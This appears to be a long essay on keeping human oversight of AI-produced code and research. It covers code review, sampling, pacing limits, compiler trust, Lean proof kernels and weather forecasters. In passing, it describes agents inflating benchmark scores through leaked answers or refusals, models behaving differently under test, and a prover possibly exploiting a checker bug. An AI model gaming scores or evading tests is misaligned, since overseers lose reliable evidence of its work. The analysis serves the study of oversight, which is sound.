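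At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. The company now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service, before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result is good evidence that an AI reviewer can add to human review. It is weaker evidence that an AI reviewer could replace human review, because the test included no bugs that people had caught. The test also left out false alarms, which take up reviewers' time, and errors that never cause an incident.

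*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a company can reduce human review without obvious harm. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44, and AI had written about 90% of them. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

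Over the same period, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combined with the growth in the total, these percentages imply that the number of changes with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no other person had reviewed rose about ninefold.

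The company was therefore somewhere between the last two columns of the table. Reviewers took longer over AI-written changes, which spent about 20% more time between the first human review and merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review. But the company kept pace mainly by having work bypass human reviewers. The same seems to be happening in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, receive no review.

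The flat revert rate is reassuring only about errors that someone notices, traces to a particular change and decides to undo instead of patching. Code that works but is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. Although the rate stayed flat, the number of reverts per developer rose by about 40%. He and colleagues add that developers may have given AI the safer changes. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out a slower decline.

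In research, errors are often even harder to notice. Suppose an agent's code accidentally lets some of a benchmark's answers into a model's training data. The code runs and the score goes up, so nobody has a reason to revert it. Other researchers may then adopt the training method because of the score, much as a wrong label passes from one protein to the next. He and colleagues have shown that a software company can merge three times as much code without a rise in the errors that developers notice and undo. To learn about the errors that go unnoticed, a laboratory would need some other measure, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that are caught.

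### More reviewers or more automation

A laboratory that produces eight times as much code needs eight times as many reviewing hours to give it the same attention. It could find some of those hours by moving people from writing code to checking it, which Chan and colleagues list among the ways automation could narrow the oversight gap. They also note that a company may instead use the saved time to advance its models' capabilities, or employ fewer researchers. At the company He and colleagues studied, the added reviewers covered only part of the growth.

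Chip design shows that an industry can do better at verification by making it a profession with its own jobs and budget. But chip companies added verification engineers over many years, while AI agents at OpenAI went from working fewer hours than the human staff to working three times as many in a single summer. Reviewers of alignment research also need to understand it, so most candidates would otherwise be doing the research themselves.

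Automated checks can grow as fast as the code does, which is why companies turn to them first, but they still leave work for people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Among developers whose projects had AI comments on pull requests, 89% checked whether those comments were valid, which is a form of review. The results did not support the idea that AI removes the difficulty of a heavy review load. The interviews suggested that developers often adopt AI reviewers because they have too much to read, so a link between heavy use and heavy workloads doesn't mean that the tools fail.

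Anthropic's retrospective test gives a rough idea of how much automated review can help. An AI reviewer that catches a third of the bugs people miss still lets two-thirds of them through. If the volume of code grew eightfold while the rate of bugs and the quality of human review stayed the same, more than five times as many bugs would get through as before, even with the AI reviewer. A better AI reviewer, or an AI author that made fewer mistakes, would reduce that number. The calculation assumes that an AI reviewer is as good at finding errors in AI-written code as in human-written code, but two AI systems may miss the same errors. Proof checkers, which test every step of a formally written proof, avoid that problem, but only for claims that someone can state formally.

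### Checking a sample

A laboratory that can't check everything can choose changes at random, check them thoroughly and estimate how common errors are in the rest. The sample size it needs depends on how rare the errors are. If a reviewer who misses nothing checks 300 random changes and finds no serious error, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all changes contain one. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 do would take about 30,000 checks without finding an error. If the reviewer finds only half of the errors, the laboratory needs roughly twice as many checks in either case.

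Random sampling works well for common mistakes that are easy to reverse. A laboratory can use it to notice when quality is slipping, and then check more. It is little use against a rare error with serious consequences, such as a flaw in the test used to decide whether a model is safe to release. The sample gives an estimate of average quality, but it will probably miss the change that contains the error.

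Reviewers can instead concentrate on the changes that could do the most damage. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and keep track of which code people no longer examine. Another criterion, drawn from the protein databases, is how many later results will depend on a piece of work. An error in a script that one researcher runs once does limited harm, whereas an error in a shared evaluation tool can affect every experiment that uses it. Someone still has to judge the risk of a change before reading it, and a serious flaw can look routine if that person relies on a description written by the agent that made the change.

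### Slowing production

A field can also produce less until its checkers catch up. In October 2026 arXiv, the largest server for scientific papers not yet peer reviewed, limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people used to be limited in how fast they could write papers, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only a few unusually prolific submitters. Monthly submissions doubled in the eight years to September 2024, reaching 20,569, and then almost doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

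The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the rule applies to the person who submits a paper and not to every author, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns to submit. Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the cap, arguing that it lets moderators' available time determine how much science enters the record each month and holds back researchers who use AI to get from question to result in days. Rejected papers count towards the limit too. Avasthi's objection applies to any such cap, since it delays good work along with bad and doesn't itself improve the checking. A cap is easier to defend if it is temporary and the checkers use the time to improve the checking. For example, Cohen (2026), director of SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, which eased the pressure on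 moderators while a committee drafted a new policy.

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows both what a slowdown inside a laboratory can achieve and how it can fall short. On July 20, in response to the security breach, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. During the two-week pause, the company in effect moved resources from production to checking, since most of the computing power that still went to reinforcement learning on Astra, its newest class of model, was for testing the new safety and security measures.

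The next restriction came on August 7, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities and required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. This time, researchers found other experiments to run. Over the following week, computing power for Astra fell by a further 59%, but computing power for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Total use in the training workloads that OpenAI examined hardly changed. This shift may reduce risk if the other models are less dangerous, but it doesn't give reviewers less to check. A laboratory that wants its reviewers to catch up has to limit the total amount of work, or at least the amount that goes ahead without review.

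In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in September that companies across the industry should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in November, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. A company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

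The rule favours checking over production because a company could still use the new model for safety research during the wait. But a fixed period is a crude way to do this, because it ends on a set date whether or not anyone has finished checking. Agents running on the previous model would also keep producing code and experiments in the meantime. Chip engineers, by contrast, set coverage targets and can hold a design back until they meet them. Amodei's proposals include a condition closer to this practice, under which the government could block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That condition depends on tests that can show whether safety has improved.

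Most criticism of the waiting period is that it is too short. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes, as an optimistic case, that runaway self-improvement would pass through six more generations of Claude. At 14 days each, Anthropic's voluntary waits would add 84 days in all. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports a waiting period but wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project, to which Lifland belongs, modelled a 60-to-90-day rule that began in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, however small. In the median result, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, roughly the length of a single waiting period. The 14-day version delayed it by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that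 the waits would cause little delay in total.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies devote to AI research, which would limit the work of every model, old or new. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the premise that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

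Amodei rejects calls for a full pause. He argues that it would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are large. Under its own policy, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and each could verify that the rest had. Verifying a pause is a separate problem from checking research, and in some ways harder, since a company can hide a training run much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo.

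## When experts can safely stop inspecting the work

When experts can't read all of their field's output, they can decide that some of it no longer needs reading. Programmers decided this about machine code, the instructions a processor carries out, and few regret it. They remain in the loop one level up, where they read and change the source code that a compiler translates into machine code.

### How programmers stopped reading machine code

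Backus led the IBM team that built Fortran, the first widely used high-level language. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, he recalls that before 1954 programmers wrote almost everything in machine code or in assembly language, a thin notation for machine code. Programmers saw their work as a creative art, and Backus agrees that writing an efficient program took human inventiveness. They had to fit the program into a tiny memory, and Backus (1976) adds that they had to use every trick they knew to make it run fast enough to justify the cost of the machine.

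The resistance to "automatic programming", as people called software that wrote machine code, was therefore mostly about speed. Many of the systems available in the early 1950s made programs run five or ten times slower than hand-written code. The Fortran team feared that programmers would reject a compiler whose output ran half as fast as hand-written code, so it put much of its effort into optimisation. Backus et al. (1957) reported that the project took two and a half years and 18 person-years of work. They also reported that Fortran had reduced the work of preparing a problem and produced efficient programs, as they had hoped. They were judging their own product, but customers seem to have agreed. In an April 1958 survey of 26 sites with IBM's 704 computer, more than half used Fortran for most of their problems.

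Speed won users over, but it didn't show that the output was correct. For years, programmers continued to study printouts of the machine's memory when a program failed. Several things gradually gave them less reason to do so.

At first Fortran meant whatever IBM's compiler did with it, but in 1966 an American standards body published a definition that belonged to no single compiler, which gave users grounds for saying that a compiler was wrong. Compilers also came to produce the same machine code from the same source code and settings, so yesterday's test result still holds today and anyone can reproduce a fault. Developers built up test suites of small programs with known answers, often adding one for each bug they fixed. Finally, a popular compiler has so many users that someone soon finds and reports a fault that affects ordinary code.

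### How far compilers deserve the trust

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah tested how well these safeguards had worked. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, then compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The method relied on the language definition, which leaves the meaning of some programs open. Csmith had to avoid those programs because correct compilers can produce different results for them.

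Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The developers of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, enough to hold up a release. Decades of testing and use had left many faults in place, and a better automatic test found them. Programmers comparing thousands of machine instructions with the source would probably have missed many of these faults too, because the bugs needed odd combinations of features that are more common in random programs than in ordinary ones.

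One compiler, CompCert, did much better than the others. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, had built it along with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes. Csmith tested the 2011 version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. It had found errors in earlier versions, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. In one case, the proof relied on a formal description of the PowerPC processor that left out a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert produced an instruction that the real processor could not represent.

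A deliberately altered compiler is harder to guard against. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A C compiler is itself written in C, and its developers build each new version with the old one. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the login program and inserts a secret password into it.
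2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. Build the altered compiler once, install it and restore the original source.

Anyone who now reads the compiler's source finds nothing wrong, yet every compiler they build from it still contains the attack. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from a tool they can't trust.

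David A. Wheeler later worked out a defence. A tester builds the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. This second build should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source, but the two will differ if the suspect compiler contains hidden code that the unrelated one lacks. The test works only because compilers produce repeatable output and because someone has written a second, unrelated compiler.

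AI laboratories also use each model to help build the next, and a trait that one model passed to the next through training data would not appear in the training code. Wheeler's comparison cannot detect such a trait, because two separately trained models never match bit for bit, even if both are sound.

### Conditions for dropping inspection

Reading the work is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of reading (*k*). The harm prevented is *r* × *d* × *h*, where *r* is how often the work contains a serious error, *d* is the chance that the reader detects it and *h* is the harm it would do. Suppose that a compiler introduces a serious error into one program in 10,000, that each error costs $20,000 and that a reader finds half of them. Reading a program's machine code then saves $1 on average, but costs far more than that in a programmer's time.

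In practice people seldom know *r* or *h* in advance. Programmers had good reason to think that both were low for compilers because four conditions held, at least roughly:

- Precise specification: people can state what counts as correct before they see the output, in enough detail that they would agree on whether it passes.
- Independent check: something that does not share the producer's faults tests the output.
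- Errors that show themselves: a mistake that gets through causes a visible failure that people can trace and repair before it does lasting harm.
- Stable process: the system that does the work next month is much like the one that earned the good record.

A specification is the hardest condition to give up, because without one nobody can tell whether a test has passed. The other conditions can partly make up for each other. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, a weak check may be enough. If a strong check covers every output, the producer doesn't need to be stable, because its past record no longer matters. Chip designers can't count on mistakes being harmless and easy to spot, so they spend heavily on checking before manufacture. Mathematicians in 2026 rely on a strong check. The AI models that write their proofs change every few months, but a proof checker tests each proof from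 beginning to end.

### How a small kernel checks a large proof

In the proof checker Lean, a person or an AI model writes both the statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to a small program called the kernel, which checks them against a fixed set of logical rules. For example, a proof that uses a lemma about even numbers has to supply a number and a proof that the number is even. The kernel allows the conclusion only if both match exactly what the lemma requires. If any step fails, it rejects the whole proof.

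*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that all trust rests on the kernel, the small component that checks proofs. The rest of the system can be clumsy or even deceptive without making a false theorem pass. Mathematicians therefore don't need to ask how an AI model found its proof, and they can export the proof to other checkers in case the kernel has a bug.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel wrongly accepted. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days later another user reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the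 report. The disproof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had already fixed.

If two checkers each accept one wrong proof in 1,000 and their faults are unrelated, a randomly chosen wrong proof will get past both about one time in a million. That estimate doesn't apply to a prover that searches for a proof both will accept. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

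In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. But within days, a search with an AI model specialised in security found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that the second checker nanoda caught all of them. Breitner has yet to see an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

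*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is partly circular. A fault in the compiler that builds con-leche could also undo the guarantee, as in Thompson's attack. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language with a different compiler, reasoning that the two compilers are very unlikely to share a fault. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

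### What people still have to check

A proof assistant's kernel can check that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

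This slip would do little damage, since Lean should reject any proof of a false statement. The more dangerous slips make a statement true but too easy to prove. For instance, if a definition accidentally describes no object, every claim about "all such objects" is true, and Lean will accept a proof from which mathematicians learn nothing.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually judge a short statement quickly, but some statements depend on a lot of code. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's main library. People can also overlook that a paper's code doesn't state its main theorem at all. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and Xena found that the main theorem was missing from the code in around 38 of 290 cases. OpenAI had never claimed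 that the code included it, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. Lean code is still a good sign, as the three papers that OpenAI has since retracted because of a sign error had none.

The written argument needs separate checking. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that an AI model translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning until it passes. They argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. One of their examples is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, where they found that the formal proof did not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but someone who studies the written proof to learn the method may be learning from an unchecked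 argument.

Running the check can itself be hard. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. An outsider without such help would have had to trust the company's claim about the proof.

### Errors that experts had missed

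The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles covering roughly 15,000 pages, which hardly anyone could read in full. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a complete version of the proof in Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

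Most of the errors found in the published work were minor, such as misprints, faulty tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the record were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification of finite simple groups depends. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a 1986 proof by Walter relied on a claim that fails for a particular group, PSL₂(49). Axiom's team consulted two of the field's experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and proved a new result to fill the gap. The theorem was true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues set out the alternative route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

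The faulty claim had been in print for 40 years in a field with many capable readers. Errors in pure mathematics can go unnoticed, and for a proof of this length, human reading was a weaker check than the proof assistant's kernel. If correctness is the only concern, mathematicians lose little by not reading such a proof line by line.

Experts still have to read the definitions. Xena reports that the formal statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines, including definitions of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general family, and that no one had yet said they had checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If one of them described the wrong group, the true group would be missing from the list and the theorem would probably be false. But the proof's success doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to include extra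 groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

With the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, experts went on to study the proof itself. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree *d* and its value varies appreciably, at least one input has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*), meaning that flipping it changes the value noticeably on average. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had shown that the conjecture, if true, would rule out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, where speed is measured by how many times a computer reads its input. An attempted proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

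Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the result in November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Its research system, running on a non-public Anthropic model, had a proof by the third day. Lean accepted that proof and two later refinements. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу, яку не могли розв’язати* (2026) adds that four researchers who had earlier proved a special case began writing a shorter account for other mathematicians. By the time Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Lean had already settled whether the proof was correct, but understanding it allowed the experts to explain the idea, look for other uses of it and notice if the formal statement did not express the intended conjecture.

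### Is a proof enough without understanding?

Not every proof gets such readers. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra for some of the paper's key claims, the model had to combine statements from all over the paper. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on a single day in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that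 had been open since the 1970s.

Some of the most prominent mathematicians had objected to this race before either release. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but hold that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians then simplified those ideas over years of talks and discussion until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false answers, announced in a rush and with too little credit to earlier work, will break this process. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed.

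The view was not new. The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics had appeared three months earlier. In a Leiden University article (2026), the Fields medallist Peter Scholze praised the declaration and said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, so building on machine-checked proofs extends an existing practice. Doğan thinks the medallists are right about understanding but too easy on their own profession. For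 decades, universities and journals have rewarded people for producing papers, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at it.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, also disputes the premise. Gowers, another Fields medallist, has early access to some of OpenAI's models but has never taken payment from the company. He thinks mathematicians range from those who seek understanding to solve problems to those who solve problems to understand, and that the field has benefited from both. He accepts, though, that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the attempt taught him how sequences of differences behave.

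Nguyen is right that a person can safely use a proved theorem without knowing why it is true, because a theorem always holds when its assumptions do. Most results in AI research lack that guarantee. If a training method makes one model more honest and nobody knows why, researchers can't tell whether it will work on a larger model or under different training. Understanding why the method worked is part of the evidence that it will work again, so AI researchers can't separate correctness from understanding nearly as easily as mathematicians can.

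### Which AI research tasks meet the conditions

Judged by these conditions, the comparison of coding agents with compilers is weak. An English request rarely specifies the result exactly, an agent may write different code each time it receives the same request, and laboratories replace the underlying model every few months. One model's track record provides little evidence of how its successor will perform. Researchers therefore can't rely on a stable process and have to rely on checks of each output, and tasks differ greatly in how good those checks can be.

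| Task | Precise specification | Independent check | Errors show themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up code against fixed tests | Yes: same results, less time | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the tests or the timer | Mostly |
| Repair a crashed training job | Mostly: the job should run as designed | Partly: people can rerun it | Crashes do; subtle changes to the training may not |
| Reproduce a published result | Yes: the published figures | Yes, if the agent cannot copy the figures | Mostly |
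| Raise a benchmark score | Only for the score, not for the ability it stands for | Partly: fresh test questions | Often not: leaked answers raise the score |
| Choose a research direction | No | Little beyond other experts' opinions | Slowly, if at all |
| Conclude that a model is safe | No | Weak: tests may share the same blind spots | Perhaps only after release |

Speeding up code, as in the exercise that Anthropic gives each new model, is the task most like compilation. Researchers could reasonably use the faster code without reading it, as long as the tests cover the cases they care about and the agent can't tamper with the tests. People still have to choose the tests, just as mathematicians have to read the formal statement of a theorem.

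A benchmark score can mislead even when the code that computes it has no bugs. Suppose researchers ask an agent to make a model more truthful and measure the result with a set of questions. The agent's method may teach the model to decline any question that looks difficult. If the scoring counts only false answers, the score improves, although the model knows no more than before and may be less useful. Testing on new questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same scoring would still reward the model for declining. Someone has to read the model's answers to judge whether it improved in the way the researchers wanted.

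Concluding that a model is safe is harder still, because the conclusion has to cover situations nobody has tested, including some in which the model might have reason to behave differently than it does in tests. No one has a formal definition of "safe" that a proof checker could use. The task also lacks clear success criteria, and human judgment on it is systematically unreliable, so an expert's review doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is right. An error may stay hidden until many people are using the model, or until it has helped to train the next one.

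Some parts of a safety assessment meet the conditions. Software can confirm that every test ran, that the results table matches the logs, and that the model tested is the one the company plans to release. Handing over those parts gives experts more time to examine whether passing these tests shows that the model is safe to release, since no independent check can yet replace them there.

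## How experts' roles change and when their judgment stops helping

Experts who no longer inspect every result can still decide which results to believe, what to try next and when to overrule the machine. In most fields it is hard to tell whether their judgment improves the outcome. Weather forecasting is an exception, because forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather, and for decades people and computers have made forecasts for the same places on the same days.

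### From drawing charts to correcting the computer

Until the 1950s, forecasters plotted observations on a map, drew lines of equal pressure through them by hand and judged from experience where the highs and lows would move. Computers took over that judgment first. A numerical model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how pressure, temperature, wind and moisture will change in each cell. In 1958, forecasters in the United States began to receive the results early enough to use them, and the national 30-hour pressure charts improved dramatically. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, recalls that many "wise old forecasters" had said numerical forecasting would never work.

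The models described broad patterns, so forecasters still had to turn them into local forecasts, such as tomorrow's high in Chicago. In the early 1970s, a technique called Model Output Statistics (MOS) began to automate that step too. MOS compares a model's past output with the weather a station recorded, then uses the relationship to correct new output. If the model usually runs three degrees too warm in a certain valley, MOS subtracts three degrees. Forecasters now received a finished local forecast, which they could change or pass on.

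The preface to *The Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970s* (1969) mentions forecasters' interest in, and in some cases concern about, what automation would leave for them to do. By 1977 Snellman, who ran scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, thought many had stopped forecasting. A forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's figures, put them into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. Snellman called the slow spread of this habit "meteorological cancer".

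According to Snellman, forecasters who departed from the computer's guidance usually faced criticism when they were wrong but seldom got praise when they were right. A forecaster who cares about their reputation will therefore leave the guidance alone even when they have a good reason to change it.

Snellman's evidence for a decline was thin. The national charts had stopped improving after 1969, which could mean that forecasters had begun to defer to the computer, or only that the models had stopped improving and people had reached the limit of what they could add. Snellman suspected some of both. Better evidence came from an effort to reverse the decline. From December 1975, the western region scored each office's rain forecasts by how much they improved on MOS and sent out the rankings every week. The forecasters' lead over MOS, which had been shrinking, grew that winter, and for the later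 forecast periods it was larger than ever before. The data cover only one winter of a programme that Snellman's own staff had designed, but they suggest that the forecasters had been adding less than they could.

### Ordinary days and dangerous ones

Snellman estimated that a forecaster working with the computer did roughly 10% better than the computer alone. A generation later, that advantage had largely disappeared. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, compared official forecasts for 30 American cities from July to early November 2003 with MOS forecasts from four models and with a plain average of the four.

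| | Forecasters | Average of four MOS forecasts | Best single MOS forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature error, all days (°F) | 2.35 | 2.29 | 2.56 |
| Temperature error, days that differed by 10 °F from the day before | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.63 |
| Error score for chance of rain (lower is better) | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

The forecasters' temperature errors were about 8% smaller than those of the best single MOS forecast, but slightly larger than those of the average of the MOS forecasts, which takes no meteorological knowledge to calculate. The forecasters still beat the average on the first day's high temperature. They clearly relied on MOS, because their errors rose and fell with its errors. In summer the average was a little too cool, and the forecasters' predictions were too cool by slightly less. When the weather changed in September and the average became too warm, the forecasters'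 predictions were also too warm, but they had again corrected part of the error.

The forecasters fell further behind on days of sharp temperature change, although one might expect people to do better in unusual weather. The journal version, Baars and Mass (2005), *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, covered a full year, and its results were more favourable to the forecasters. The average was still as good or better at nearly all 29 locations, but the forecasters compared best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. Whether people help on unusual days therefore depends partly on whether "unusual" means a sharp change in temperature or a large departure from the seasonal norm.

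Specialists at the Weather Prediction Center, which issues national forecasts of heavy rain, did better. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) reviewed two decades of its work in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. For next-day rain of an inch or more, the centre's forecasters scored 20 to 40% better than the two main American models and 5 to 15% better than the leading European one. When they changed a MOS temperature by 8 °F or more, the forecast generally became much more accurate. But they did not beat the best statistical product, which combined many model runs and corrected them for local conditions.

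An average score over all days can hide poor performance on the days that matter most. In 1976 Snellman's region compared forecasters with MOS at 16 airports. A cloud base below 1,000 feet can close an airport to some aircraft. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of these low clouds, while MOS predicted only 11%. For visibility under three miles, the figures were about a third and 13%. Yet the two sets of forecasts got equal marks on the Weather Service's standard score, which didn't measure differences within the dangerous categories. A manager who relied on that score could have removed the forecasters and lost more than half of the correct warnings of low cloud.

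Hurricanes are an extreme case of a rare and costly event. *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Franklin, 2006) shows that in the season of Hurricane Katrina, the centre's official forecasts of storm tracks consistently beat the individual weather models and much of the guidance that combined several of them. As with temperatures in 2003, a combination of models was the hardest to beat.

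### Forecasters beside AI weather models

The newest models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, rather than solving equations for it, and they produce a forecast in minutes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally in February 2025, and the American weather agency followed that December. In preliminary comparisons for the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model predicted storm tracks better than any other individual model.

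Forecasters now have to decide how much to trust an AI model. In October 2025, while Melissa was still a tropical storm south of Haiti, about 40 of the 50 runs in the DeepMind forecast showed it becoming a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest category. Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty at the National Hurricane Center, predicted that it would strengthen exceptionally fast to Category 4 and wrote that Category 5 remained possible. The AI model supplied much of the evidence for his forecast, and Papin judged that evidence strong enough to act on. Within days, Melissa struck Jamaica at Category 5.

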